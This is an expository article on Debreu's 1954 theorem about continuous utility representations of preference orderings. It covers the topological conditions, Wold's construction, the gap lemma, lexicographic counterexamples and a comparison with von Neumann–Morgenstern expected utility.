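# Debreu's representation theorem for continuous preference orderings

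## What Debreu proved and how to check the assumptions

Debreu's representation theorem gives conditions under which a single continuous function represents an entire preference ranking, assigning higher numbers to better options and the same number to equally good ones. The economist Gérard Debreu published it in 1954, and it remains a standard justification for using a continuous utility function to describe a consumer's preferences.

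Ten options make 45 pairs to compare, and a thousand make 499,500. If the options are baskets holding any quantity of rice and any quantity of beans, nobody could write out all the comparisons. Assigning one number to each basket would record the same preferences, if suitable numbers exist.

For a long time, economists took the existence of utility functions for granted. Caldini (2023), in *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space*, recounts how nineteenth-century writers such as William Stanley Jevons started from the numbers, which they regarded as amounts of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto later rebuilt the theory on comparisons alone. This approach requires a proof that a function can represent those comparisons. Herman Wold seems to have been the first to see this, in 1943–44, according to a judgement that Uyanik and Khan (2021) quote in *The Continuity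 Postulate in Economic Theory*. Wold worked with bundles of finitely many goods, while Debreu's version covers options of almost any kind.

### Preferences and utility functions

We write x ≿ y when option x is at least as good as option y. A *preference relation* is the set of all pairs (x, y) for which x ≿ y. If x ≿ y but not y ≿ x, then x is strictly better, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the two are equally good, written x ~ y. A *utility function* for the preference is a function u with u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≿ y. For someone who likes flat A best and regards flats B and C as equally good, a utility function could give A, B and C the values 2, 1 and 1, or 90, 5 and 5.

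A preference is *complete* if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Two options can be equally good under a complete preference, but they can't be incomparable. If a student cannot rank a career in medicine against one in music, a small bonus helps to show whether the two are tied or incomparable. If they are tied, the student should prefer medicine with a slightly higher salary to music. If the student still cannot rank them, the two careers are incomparable and the preference is not complete.

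A preference is *transitive* if x ≿ y and y ≿ z together give x ≿ z. Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea breaks this rule, and no utility function can represent such a cycle. Transitivity can also fail without a cycle of strict preferences. Palasek (2015), in *Existence of Continuous Euclidean Embeddings for a Weak Class of Orders*, describes an agent who prefers larger quantities but cannot detect differences up to some threshold. With a threshold of one gram, 100 grams ties with 101 and 101 ties with 102, yet 102 beats 100. A utility function would need both u(100) = u(101) = u(102) and u(102) > u(100), which is impossible.

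### Open sets, closed sets and continuity

The remaining assumptions need a notion of nearness. A *topology* on a set X is a choice of which subsets count as *open*. The empty set and X must be open, and so must any union of open sets and any intersection of finitely many open sets. A set is *closed* if its complement is open. In the usual topology of the real line, a set is open if every point in it has some interval around it that stays inside the set. The interval (0, 1) excludes both endpoints and is open, [0, 1] includes both and is closed, and [0, 1) includes only the left one and is neither.

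A preference is *continuous* if, for every option x, the set of options at least as good as x and the set of options at most as good as x are both closed. Economists call these the upper and lower contour sets of x. For a complete preference, the options strictly better than x are exactly those outside x's lower contour set, so they form an open set. This means that if y is strictly better than x, it remains so after small enough changes to either option.

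Suppose someone ranks exam marks between 0 and 100, fractions included, and cares only about reaching the pass mark of 50. This preference is complete and transitive but not continuous. The marks at most as good as 0 are those below 50, and this set is not closed, because it contains 49, 49.9, 49.99 and so on, which converge to 50, but does not contain 50 itself.

### The theorem

Debreu's theorem also restricts the space of options itself, and three more terms are needed to state it.

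A space is *separable* if it has a countable subset (one whose members can be put in a finite or infinite list) that meets every non-empty open set. The real line is separable because the fractions are countable and every open interval contains one. A space is *connected* if it is not the union of two non-empty open sets with no point in common. The interval [0, 1] is connected, but removing the point ½ disconnects it. A space is *second countable* if it has a countable collection of open sets such that every open set is a union of sets in the collection. On the real line, the open intervals with fractions as endpoints form such a collection.

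The theorem then reads:

> Let ≿ be a complete, transitive and continuous preference on a topological space X. If X is second countable, or if X is connected and separable, then ≿ has a continuous utility function u: X → ℝ.

Credit for the theorem is divided. The mathematician Samuel Eilenberg proved the connected and separable case in 1941 for rankings in which no two distinct options tie. Debreu allowed ties, which economics generally needs because a consumer is normally indifferent among many bundles. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, cite this version as Theorem I of the 1954 paper. In a later article, they call the extension straightforward and consider Debreu's own contribution to be "the second theorem" and a new method of proof based on a lemma about gaps. Estevez Toranzo, Garcia Cutrin and colleagues (1993), in *A Note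 on Representation of Preferences*, also attribute the second countable case to Debreu, using his older term, "perfectly separable". Debreu repaired a gap in the proof in 1964, and Bosi and Estevan (2024), in *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions*, cite the 1964 paper for the second countable statement.

The 1954 paper appeared in *Decision Processes*, a volume that grew out of a seminar held in Santa Monica in the summer of 1952. Suppes (1955), in a review of the volume, described the paper's conditions as "sufficient", so a preference ordering that does not meet all of them may still have a utility representation. Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960) contains different theorems, on additive utility and on utility whose differences are meaningful.

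### Neither space condition implies the other

Every second countable space is separable, because choosing one point from each non-empty set in a countable base gives a countable set that meets every non-empty open set. But a second countable space need not be connected. For example, [0, 1] ∪ [2, 3] with its usual distances is second countable, because its intersections with the open intervals with rational endpoints form a countable base. It is not connected, because it is the union of [0, 1] and [2, 3], which are disjoint and each open within it.

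For the other direction, take an uncountable set, fix a point p in it, and let the open sets be the empty set and every set that contains p. The space is connected because any two non-empty open sets share p, and separable because {p} is dense. For every other point q, the pair {p, q} is open, and the only smaller non-empty open set is {p}. A list of open sets that generates {p, q} as a union must therefore contain {p, q} itself. There are uncountably many such pairs, so no countable list generates all the open sets.

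The only continuous preference on this space is indifference among all options. Both contour sets of p contain p, and a closed set that contains p must be the whole space, so a continuous preference has to rank every option level with p. Other examples allow nontrivial preferences. Let the options be all functions from the real line to itself, and let an open set be any union of sets that each restrict a function's values at finitely many points to open intervals. This space is connected. It is also separable, since polynomials with rational coefficients come arbitrarily close to any function at any finite number of points. It is not second countable, because a countable list of open sets can constrain the values at only countably many points. Ranking the functions by their value at 0 gives a nontrivial continuous preference on this space.

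Some encyclopedia articles list the conditions in order of increasing generality, which wrongly implies that every connected and separable space is second countable. The error is harmless for metric spaces, because every separable metric space is second countable. The balls of rational radius around the points of a countable dense subset form a countable base. Separability is therefore enough to guarantee that every continuous preference on a metric space has a utility function. It is also necessary, since Hervés-Beloso reports in *Continuous Preference Orderings Representable by Utility Functions* that every nonseparable metric space has a continuous preference with no utility function.

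### The checks in order

Anyone using the theorem needs to settle five things. The example is a consumer who ranks bundles of x kilograms of rice and y kilograms of beans by total weight, x + y.

1. Name the options. They are all pairs (x, y) in which neither number is negative.
2. Name the topology. Ordinary distance in the plane will do: two bundles are close if they hold nearly the same amounts of each food.
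3. Test completeness and transitivity. Any two bundles have total weights, and of two numbers one is always at least as large as the other. Transitivity carries over from numbers in the same way. The bundles (3, 1) and (2, 2) tie.
4. Test the contour sets. The bundles at least as good as (3, 1) are those with x + y ≥ 4, and the bundles at most as good are those with x + y ≤ 4. Each region includes the boundary line x + y = 4, so each is closed. For a general bundle (a, b), replace 4 by a + b.
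5. Test the space. A straight line joins any two bundles without leaving the set, so the set is connected. Bundles with fractional coordinates make it separable, and discs with fractional centres and radii, cut down to the set, make it second countable. Either condition on the space would have been enough.

So a continuous utility function exists. In this example we already knew that, since x + y is one. The theorem is more useful when we know only a preference's properties and have no formula for it.

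A continuous utility function may still exist when the fifth check fails. For example, suppose the real line has its usual order and every subset is open. The space is then neither connected nor second countable, as *Existence of an order-preserving function on normally preordered spaces* points out, but u(x) = x is a continuous utility function for it. Palasek lists another sufficient condition, separability together with local connectedness, where local connectedness means that every point has arbitrarily small connected neighbourhoods.

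On a connected space, the third and fourth checks are not independent. David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that a transitive preference on such a space must be complete if at least one option is strictly better than another, the contour sets are closed, and the sets of strictly better and strictly worse options are open. Suppose the consumer regards one bundle as at least as good as another exactly when it has at least as much of both foods. This preference is transitive and its contour sets are closed, but it leaves (2, 0) and (0, 2) unranked. By Schmeidler's theorem, its strict sets cannot all be open. For example, (2, 1) is strictly better than (1, 1), but reducing the amount of the second food even slightly, as in (2, 0.99), gives a bundle that is not comparable with (1, 1).

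Khan and Uyanık use results of this kind to argue that continuity is more than a harmless technicality and that a finite set of observations can refute it. In their example, a person whose options are the non-negative numbers picks 1 from {0, 1}, 2 from {1, 2} and 0 from {2, 0}. If the person's preference is complete and has no ties, these choices violate transitivity. Eilenberg had shown that a complete and continuous preference without ties on a connected space must be transitive, so the preference can't be continuous. Their point seems right, but it depends on the extra assumptions, because if ties are allowed, the same three choices might show only that the person was indifferent and picked at random.

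### Countable sets and the choice of topology

If the set of options is finite or countable, completeness and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist. With the options listed as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, one such function u(x) is the sum of the weights 2⁻ⁿ over every n for which x ≿ xₙ. If x ≿ y, then by transitivity x ≿ xₙ whenever y ≿ xₙ, so the sum for x includes every weight in the sum for y, and u(x) ≥ u(y). If x ≻ y, the sum for x also includes the weight of x itself, which the sum for y leaves out, so u(x) > u(y). The argument does not extend to uncountable sets because uncountably many positive weights cannot have a finite sum.

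That proof does not use continuity. If we declare every subset open, which gives the *discrete topology*, every subset is also closed. Every contour set is therefore closed, so every preference is continuous. For example, the pass-or-fail ranking of exam marks is discontinuous under ordinary distance but continuous under the discrete topology. At the opposite extreme, if only the empty set and the whole space are open, the only continuous complete preference is indifference among all options. Whether a preference is continuous thus depends on the topology. According to Uyanik and Khan, Debreu called a topology "natural" when the contour sets of the given order are closed in it.

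More open sets make it easier for a preference to be continuous, but harder for the space to be connected or separable. A countable set with the discrete topology is second countable, because its single points form a countable base, so the theorem applies. An uncountable set with the discrete topology is not even separable. The choice of topology therefore needs a justification other than getting a preference through the fourth check, for example that people can measure quantities only approximately.

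### The converse

The theorem derives a continuous utility function from a continuous preference. The converse, that every continuous function defines a continuous preference, is much easier to prove and holds on every topological space. Let u be a continuous function from X to the real numbers, and let x ≿ y mean that u(x) ≥ u(y). This preference is complete and transitive because ≥ is complete and transitive on the real numbers. The upper contour set of x is the preimage under u of [u(x), ∞), and the lower contour set is the preimage of (−∞, u(x)]. Both intervals are closed, and the preimage of a closed set under a continuous function is closed, so both contour sets are closed and the preference is continuous.

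Lecture slides from Columbia University prove the same thing with sequences, which may be easier to picture. Suppose options xₙ approach x and options yₙ approach y, with xₙ ≿ yₙ at every step, but y ≻ x. Let δ be half the difference u(y) − u(x), which is positive. Far enough along the sequences, u(xₙ) is below u(x) + δ and u(yₙ) is above u(y) − δ. These bounds are equal, so u(yₙ) > u(xₙ), which contradicts xₙ ≿ yₙ.

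A preference that fails the fourth check therefore has no continuous utility function in the topology named in the second check. It may still have a discontinuous one. For example, a function that assigns 0 to every mark below 50 and 1 to every other mark represents the pass-or-fail ranking. But a consumer who ranks bundles by rice, and considers beans only to break ties, has no utility function of any kind.

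## Constructing the utility function, and preferences that have none

Debreu's theorem guarantees that a continuous utility function exists but gives no formula for it. For bundles of goods, Herman Wold's method gives one if a bundle with more of every good is always strictly better.

### Wold's method

Let x = (x₁, x₂) be a bundle of two goods in non-negative quantities. Wold's method sets u(x) equal to the t for which x ~ (t, t), where (t, t) is the bundle with t units of each good. If a consumer regards 2 kilograms of rice and 8 of beans as exactly as good as 4 kilograms of each, the first bundle has utility 4.

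Exactly one such t exists for each bundle. The values of t for which (t, t) is at least as good as x form one set, and those for which it is at most as good form another. By completeness, every t ≥ 0 belongs to at least one of them. The first set contains any t larger than both x₁ and x₂. The second contains 0, because (x₁ + ε, x₂ + ε) is better than (0, 0) for every positive ε, and as ε shrinks to zero, continuity gives x ≿ (0, 0). Both sets are closed because the contour sets of x are closed. The half-line t ≥ 0 is connected, so two non-empty closed sets that cover it must share a point t, where x ~ (t, t). This t is unique because a larger t gives a strictly better bundle.

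The function u represents the preference because the bundle with the larger t is preferred. It is also continuous, because for each t the bundles with u(x) ≥ t form the upper contour set of (t, t), the bundles with u(x) ≤ t form its lower contour set, and both sets are closed.

Suppose the consumer ranks bundles by the product x₁x₂. The bundle (2, 8) has product 16, (2, 2) has product 4 and (8, 8) has product 64, so the t for (2, 8) lies between 2 and 8. Testing the midpoint of the remaining interval each time narrows it down:

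| t tested | Product for (t, t) | Compared with (2, 8) | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | better | 2 to 5 |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | worse | 3.5 to 5 |
| 4.25 | 18.0625 | better | 3.5 to 4.25 |
| 3.875 | 15.015625 | worse | 3.875 to 4.25 |

The intervals converge to 4, and in general u(x) = √(x₁x₂). We could have found the 4 without knowing about the product x₁x₂, by asking the consumer which of two bundles is better. Twenty questions would narrow the interval to a width of less than six millionths.

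The method also works in some spaces that are not separable. In 1965 the economist Peter Diamond studied rankings of infinite streams of yearly payoffs. He treated two streams as close if their payoffs differ only slightly in every year. There are uncountably many streams of zeros and ones, and any two different ones are a distance of 1 apart, so no countable set of streams is dense. But if higher payoffs in every year always make a stream strictly better, each bounded stream is exactly as good as some constant stream, and the constant payoff can serve as its utility.

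### Finding a countable order-dense set

Wold's method needs a line of reference bundles that get steadily better. Someone who likes sugar in tea only up to a point may have no such line, since more is not always better. The general construction replaces the line with a countable list.

A set Z of options is *order-dense* if, whenever y ≻ x, some member z of Z satisfies y ≿ z ≿ x. For example, the rational numbers are order-dense in the real line ranked by size. Either of the theorem's conditions on the space guarantees that a countable order-dense set exists.

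Suppose first that X is connected and separable, and let D be a countable dense subset. If y ≻ x, the options better than x form an open set containing y, and the options worse than y form an open set containing x. Together they cover X, because any option that is not better than x is worse than y. Since X is connected, the two open sets overlap. Their overlap, the set of options strictly between x and y, is open, so it contains a member of D. Thus D is order-dense.

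Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, uses bisection to find an option strictly between x and y when y ≻ x and the options form a convex subset of ℝⁿ. A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points. If there were no intermediate option, every point on the line joining x and y would be at least as good as y or at most as good as x. Repeated halving would then produce points of both kinds converging to a single point. By continuity, that point would be at least as good as y and at most as good as x, which contradicts y ≻ x.

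If X is second countable, it has a countable base B₁, B₂, …, and we can choose one option from each non-empty Bₙ. If some option lies strictly between x and y, the options between them form a non-empty open set, so at least one of them is a chosen option. That leaves the *jumps*, the pairs y ≻ x with nothing strictly between them. For example, ranking the numbers in [0, 1] ∪ [2, 3] by size gives a jump from 1 to 2. We handle jumps by adding the lower end of each one to the chosen options, using one option to represent all those tied with it.

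The enlarged list is still countable. For a jump from x up to y, the options worse than y form an open set containing x, so some Bₙ contains x and lies inside that set. Nothing lies strictly between x and y, so x is a best option in Bₙ. Two lower ends that are not tied cannot both be best in the same Bₙ, so different jumps correspond to different values of n, and there are only countably many jumps.

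*Continuity of Preference Relations for Separable Topologies* (Wakker 1988) uses similar arguments to prove that a utility function exists in both cases. It also proves that a complete and transitive preference has a utility function exactly when it has a countable order-dense set. If there is such a set, the formula below gives a utility function. Conversely, suppose u is a utility function. The intervals from u(x) to u(y) for different jumps do not overlap, and each contains a rational number, so there are only countably many jumps. The lower ends of the jumps, together with one option whose utility lies in each interval with rational endpoints, wherever such an option exists, form a countable order-dense set. Alain Chateauneuf calls the order-dense condition "perfect separability", which is easily confused with Debreu's term for second countability.

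### The formula

With a countable order-dense set z₁, z₂, …, define

> u(x) = (sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with zₙ ≺ x) + (sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n with zₙ ≾ x).

Tied options have the same sums. If y ≻ x, every term in the sums for x also appears in the sums for y, so we only need to find one more term for y. Some zₙ satisfies y ≿ zₙ ≿ x. If zₙ ≻ x, then 2⁻ⁿ appears in the second sum for y but not for x. If zₙ ~ x, then zₙ ≺ y, and 2⁻ⁿ appears in the first sum for y but not for x. Either way, u(y) > u(x).

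One sum was enough in the countable case because every option was on the list. Here some options may not be on the list, so one sum may not be enough. For example, if the only options are a and b, with b ≻ a, then {a} is order-dense and the list can contain only a. The second sum alone then gives both options ½, but the full formula gives u(a) = ½ and u(b) = 1.

### Closing the gaps

This function may be discontinuous. For example, suppose that larger numbers in [0, 1] are preferred to smaller ones, and that z₁, z₂, … are the fractions strictly between 0 and 1. The second sum increases by 2⁻ⁿ when x reaches zₙ, and the first sum increases by 2⁻ⁿ as soon as x passes zₙ. So u is discontinuous at every zₙ, even though v(x) = x is a continuous utility function for the same ranking.

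A simpler function has the same problem. On [0, 1], let u(x) = x for x below ½ and u(x) = x + 1 from ½ upward. The utilities fill [0, ½) and [3/2, 2], leaving the half-open gap [½, 3/2). As x approaches ½ from below, u(x) approaches ½, but u(½) = 3/2. Subtracting 1 from every utility of 3/2 or more closes the gap and preserves the ranking.

Open gaps do no harm. On [0, 1] ∪ [2, 3], the function u(x) = x is continuous although its values have the gap (1, 2). Debreu's gap lemma shows that we can always relabel utilities so that only open gaps remain. Debreu defined a *gap* of a set S of real numbers as a maximal interval, longer than a single point, that contains no member of S but has members of S on both sides. The lemma is:

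> For every set S of real numbers, there is a strictly increasing function g: S → ℝ such that every gap of g(S) is open.

To see why this is enough, apply the lemma to the utilities and let v(x) = g(u(x)). We need the sets where v(x) ≥ r and where v(x) ≤ r to be closed for every number r. If r is the utility of some option, these are that option's contour sets. If r is in an open gap, both ends of the gap are utilities of options, so the first set is the upper contour set of an option at the top end and the second is the lower contour set of an option at the bottom end. If r is a single missing number that utilities approach from both sides, each set is an intersection of contour sets, so it is closed. If r is above or below every utility, each set is either empty or the whole space.

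The lemma is harder to prove than the example with one gap suggests. In the ranking of [0, 1] with discontinuities at the fractions, there is a half-open gap of length 2⁻ⁿ on each side of u(zₙ). The total length of these gaps is 2, and all the utilities lie between 0 and 2, so closing every gap completely would give every option the same number.

The 1954 paper made an error at this step. Debreu formulated the lemma there but, according to Uyanik and Khan, fully proved it only in 1964. Ouwehand (2010), in *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma*, writes that Debreu noted the error himself in the 1964 paper and corrected it by proving the lemma. The theorem was true as stated, and only the utility function's continuity, not its existence, depends on the lemma.

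Debreu's proof takes four pages, and Ouwehand considers it too complicated for standard textbooks. Ouwehand's own proof starts with a countable dense subset Z of S that includes both ends of every jump, and assigns numbers to its members one at a time. The first gets ½. Each later member that falls between two members with numbers gets the midpoint of its nearest neighbours' numbers. A member above all those with numbers gets the midpoint of the highest number so far and 1, and a member below all of them gets the midpoint of the lowest number so far and 0.

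Cut Z into a lower part A and an upper part B, and suppose that A has no highest member or B has no lowest. If the numbers left a gap at the cut, then after enough steps the highest member of A numbered so far and the lowest member of B numbered so far would have numbers very close to the edges of the gap. Some later member of Z must fall between these two, and its number would be their midpoint, which is inside the gap. This is a contradiction, so a gap can occur only where A has a highest member and B has a lowest, and such a gap is open. Each member s of S outside Z gets the least upper bound of the numbers assigned to members of Z below s.

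The published proof puts only the lower ends of jumps into Z, although its closing remarks rely on Z containing both ends. The upper ends are needed because, if S is [0, 1] ∪ [2, 3] and Z leaves out 2, the method assigns 1 and 2 the same number.

Other proofs include an elementary one in Jaffray's *Existence of a Continuous Utility Function* (1975), which resembles Ouwehand's, and one in Beardon's *Debreu's Gap Theorem* (1992). Beardon and Ghanshyam Mehta later derived both the lemma and Debreu's representation theorems from a result about the unit interval that they credit to Wold. Herden and Mehta's *Open gaps, metrization and utility* (1996) showed that the lemma and the representation theorem can each be used to prove the other. Estevan's *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders* (2020) extended the lemma to bounded rankings with a fixed threshold of perception, like that of the agent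 who cannot detect a difference of one gram. The relabelling then has to preserve the threshold as well as the order.

The lemma also gives a result with no explicit assumption of connectedness or countability. *Continuous Lexicographic Preferences* (Knoblauch, 2003) notes that Debreu proved it in his 1964 paper: every preference with a utility function has one that is continuous in the preference's *order topology*. This is the smallest topology in which the options better than any given option, and those worse than it, form open sets. If a preference is continuous in some topology, all these sets are open there too, so a continuous preference with any utility function has a continuous one.

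### Lexicographic preferences have no utility function

A *lexicographic preference* ranks options by one criterion and uses a second only to break ties. On the plane, (x, y) is better than (x′, y′) if x > x′, or if x = x′ and y > y′. This preference is complete and transitive. Suppes mentions in his review that Debreu's 1954 article includes it as an example of an ordering that no numerical function can represent.

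Suppose the lexicographic ordering had a utility function u. For every real number x, the option (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so we can choose a rational number q(x) strictly between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). If x < x′, then (x′, 0) is better than (x, 1), so q(x) < u(x, 1) < u(x′, 0) < q(x′). Each real number would therefore have a different rational number, which is impossible because the rationals are countable and the reals are not. The proof doesn't assume that u is continuous, so it also rules out discontinuous utility functions.

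Preferences over one-dimensional options can also lack a utility function. Suppose someone ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero and, between two numbers at the same distance, prefers the positive one. For every positive x, a utility function u would have to leave an interval between u(−x) and u(x), which leads to the same contradiction.

The plane with its usual topology is connected and second countable, so the lexicographic preference must fail the theorem's continuity condition. The bundles (1 + 1/n, 0) are all better than (1, 1), but they converge to (1, 0), which is worse than (1, 1). Switching to the order topology makes the preference continuous, but then every vertical line is an open set. These lines are disjoint and there are uncountably many of them, so the space is no longer separable. Bosi and Estevan show that a collection of continuous functions can still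 represent the order on the open unit square. The first coordinate ranks any two points that differ in it, and for each r, a separate continuous function ranks the points whose first coordinate is r.

Some lexicographic rankings do have utility functions. If rice comes only in whole kilograms, u(x, y) = x + y/(1 + y) represents the consumer who looks at rice first and beans second, because the beans never add as much as 1. The absence of ties between different bundles is not an obstacle either. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, shows that a lexicographic sequence of two-valued criteria can rank every pair of bundles strictly and still have a utility representation. A decimal version is easy to write down for quantities from 0 up to but not including 1. Compare the first decimal digit of rice, then the first digit of beans, then the second digit of rice, and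 so on. Interleaving the digits gives a utility function, with (0.25, 0.71) receiving 0.2751. (Quantities such as 0.5 must not be written as 0.4999….)

Economists sometimes dismiss lexicographic preferences as unreasonable because no utility function can represent them. Knoblauch replies that this argument fails for groups. In her example, a top executive chooses between two options and passes the decision to a deputy only when indifferent. Both executives may have utility functions even though the team's ranking has none.

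### Separability alone is not enough

Lexicographic order ranks the options (r, 0) and (r, 1) for every r from 0 to 1. This preference is continuous in the order topology because this topology makes the sets of options better and worse than any given option open.

The space is separable, since the options whose first coordinate is a fraction form a countable dense set. An open set that contains (r, 1), with r < 1, contains all options with first coordinates slightly above r, and some of those coordinates are fractions. Similarly, an open set that contains (r, 0), with r > 0, contains all options with first coordinates slightly below r. The only options left are (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are in the countable set.

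Yet this preference has no utility function. Each r would again need its own interval, now between u(r, 0) and u(r, 1), and hence its own rational number. Nothing lies strictly between (r, 0) and (r, 1), so the preference has uncountably many jumps. A continuous preference has no jumps on a connected space and at most countably many on a second countable space, so neither of the theorem's two conditions can hold here.

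Wakker shows that a continuous preference on a separable space can lack a utility function only in the way this example does. His main theorem concerns the set of all pairs (r, 0) and (r, 1), with r any real number, in lexicographic order. A complete and transitive preference is continuous in some separable topology exactly when we can assign each option one of these pairs in a way that preserves the ranking. It has a utility function exactly when we can do this using both (r, 0) and (r, 1) for only countably many values of r. If the pairs (r, 2) were also options, the space would not be separable. Each (r, 1) would be the only option strictly between (r, 0) and (r, 2), so it would form an open set by itself, and no countable set can meet all of these open sets.

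## What the numbers mean, compared with von Neumann–Morgenstern utility

Debreu's theorem gives a utility function but not a unique one. If u represents a preference and f is strictly increasing, then f(u(x)) represents the same preference, because f never changes which of two numbers is larger. Every other utility function for the preference arises in this way. If v also represents the preference, then u and v both give tied options equal values, so we can define f by f(u(x)) = v(x), and f is strictly increasing because u and v rank the options identically. Utility is called *ordinal* when its numbers represent only the ranking of the options.

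### What a change of scale preserves

For the consumer who ranks bundles of rice and beans by the product x₁x₂, Wold's method gives the bundles (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) utilities of 1, 2 and 3. The product itself gives them 1, 4 and 9, and the square root of Wold's utility gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73. Moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) adds as much utility as moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) on Wold's scale, more on the product scale and less on the square-root scale. All three functions are continuous and represent the same preference, so we can't tell from the preference whether extra food matters less to someone who already has plenty.

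Rates of exchange do stay the same under a change of scale. At (2, 8), the consumer would give up about 4 grams of beans for one more gram of rice. This rate is the ratio of the partial derivatives of utility, which are 8 and 2 for the product and 1 and ¼ for Wold's function. A smooth transformation with positive slope multiplies both derivatives by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. Ordinal utility is enough for much of consumer theory, which needs only these ratios.

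Averages do not survive. Suppose someone prefers C to B and B to A, and consider three utility functions for this ranking:

| Scale | A | B | C | Average of A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Square root of the first | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If we valued a gamble by averaging the numbers assigned to its outcomes, an even chance of A or C would be better than B on the first scale, worse on the second and equally good on the third. The person's ranking of A, B and C includes no comparisons with gambles, so it gives no reason to choose one scale over another.

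Lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh describe how Debreu handled uncertainty without averages. He treated an umbrella on a rainy day and an umbrella on a sunny day as different goods, and the consumer ranks bundles of such goods. A complete, transitive and continuous preference over these bundles has an ordinary continuous utility function. The approach is correct but hard to apply, and it hides the role of probability, even though an umbrella for rainy days should become more attractive as rain becomes more likely.

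### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made probabilities part of the options. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. For lotteries p and q, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q gives p with probability α and q otherwise. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, list the four axioms as follows:

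1. *Completeness*, as in Debreu's theorem, with lotteries as the options.
2. *Transitivity*, again as in Debreu's theorem.
3. *Independence*: for all lotteries p, q and r and every α above 0 and up to 1, p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r.
4. *Continuity*: if p ≿ q ≿ r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

If you prefer p to q, independence requires you also to prefer a coin toss that gives p on heads and r on tails to one that gives q on heads and r on tails.

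The theorem, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947, reads as follows for finitely many outcomes:

A preference ≿ over lotteries satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that p ≿ q exactly when Σpᵢuᵢ ≥ Σqᵢuᵢ. Another function v represents the same preference in this way if and only if v = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b.

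Here uᵢ is the utility of outcome i, so each sum is a lottery's expected utility. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, give a proof that closely resembles Wold's method, with lotteries between the best and worst outcomes in place of the reference bundles (t, t). Continuity implies that each outcome is as good as one of these lotteries, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. Independence lets us replace each outcome in any lottery with its equivalent lottery without making the whole better or worse. The result is a lottery between the best and worst outcomes in which the chance of the best is Σpᵢuᵢ. Independence also implies that a larger chance of the best outcome is better, so we can compare lotteries by comparing these sums.

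This gives meaning to the first two scales in the table. One person may be indifferent between B and a gamble that gives C with 25% probability and A otherwise. If A is set at 0 and C at 1, B then has a utility of 0.25, and multiplying all three by 4 gives 0, 1 and 4. Another person may need a 75% chance of C to be indifferent, which gives 0, 3 and 4. The two people rank A, B and C the same way but rank some gambles differently.

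Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves ratios of differences unchanged, so for the first person the gap between A and B is always a quarter of the gap between A and C. Utility with this property is *cardinal*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* points out that √u represents the same preference as u when there is no uncertainty, but a very different preference when u is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function and the options are lotteries.

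The uniqueness result applies only to utility functions on outcomes used to calculate expected values. If U(p) is the expected utility of a lottery p, then U(p)³ ranks lotteries in the same order, although it is not generally an expected value. U is therefore as ordinal a representation of the preference over lotteries as any function from Debreu's theorem is of the preference it represents.

Cardinal utility also does not necessarily measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. A person might value every extra day of holiday equally and still take 5 days for certain over an even chance of 0 or 10, because they dislike risk. Their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for 5 days would then be more than halfway from their utility for 0 days to their utility for 10. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, treats comparisons of preference differences and choices between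 lotteries as separate problems, each with its own axioms. The numbers also may not correspond to anything in the person's mind. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild contrasts theorists who regard utilities as psychologically real with those who hold only that people act as if they maximised expected utility.

### Two kinds of continuity

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom concerns mixtures of lotteries and needs no topology on the outcomes, which could be three jobs. Debreu's continuity condition concerns options that lie close together, so it requires a topology. A preference can satisfy either condition without the other.

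A student who wants only to maximise the chance of an exam mark of at least 50 satisfies all four axioms, because this chance is the expected utility when u is 0 for marks below 50 and 1 for marks of 50 or more. But the student's ranking of the marks themselves is the pass-or-fail ranking, which is not continuous under ordinary distance.

Osborne and Rubinstein's example of a pessimist, who judges a lottery by the worst prize that could occur, shows the reverse. If the prizes are sums of money, the pessimist's ranking of prizes received for sure is continuous, since u(x) = x represents it. But suppose the pessimist prefers a to b and b to c. A mixture of a and c with any chance of c is only as good as c, and a itself is better than b, so no mixture is exactly as good as b.

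If the options are lotteries on finitely many outcomes, Debreu's condition implies the mixture axiom. The mixtures of p and r form a line segment, so one of them ties with q for the same reason that some bundle (t, t) ties with x in Wold's method. The converse holds if the preference also satisfies the other three axioms, because expected utility is a continuous function of the probabilities.

Shakerinava and colleagues describe a violation of the mixture axiom that some designers of safe AI systems might want. One outcome is so catastrophic that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Suppose p and q are safe, and p is better than q. A mixture of p with the catastrophe is worse than q however small the chance of catastrophe, but p itself is better, so no mixture ties with q. Debreu's condition also fails, because these mixtures converge to p as the chance of catastrophe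 shrinks.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954, in the same volume as Debreu's paper, that without assuming the mixture axiom, expected utility still represents any preference that satisfies the other three axioms, but the utilities are vectors compared lexicographically. If there are finitely many outcomes, these vectors need only finitely many components. In the catastrophe example, two numbers are enough: the probability of avoiding the catastrophe, and an ordinary expected utility that matters only when those probabilities are equal. No real-valued function can represent this preference, for the same reason as with lexicographic preferences on the plane.

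### Debreu's theorem applied to lotteries

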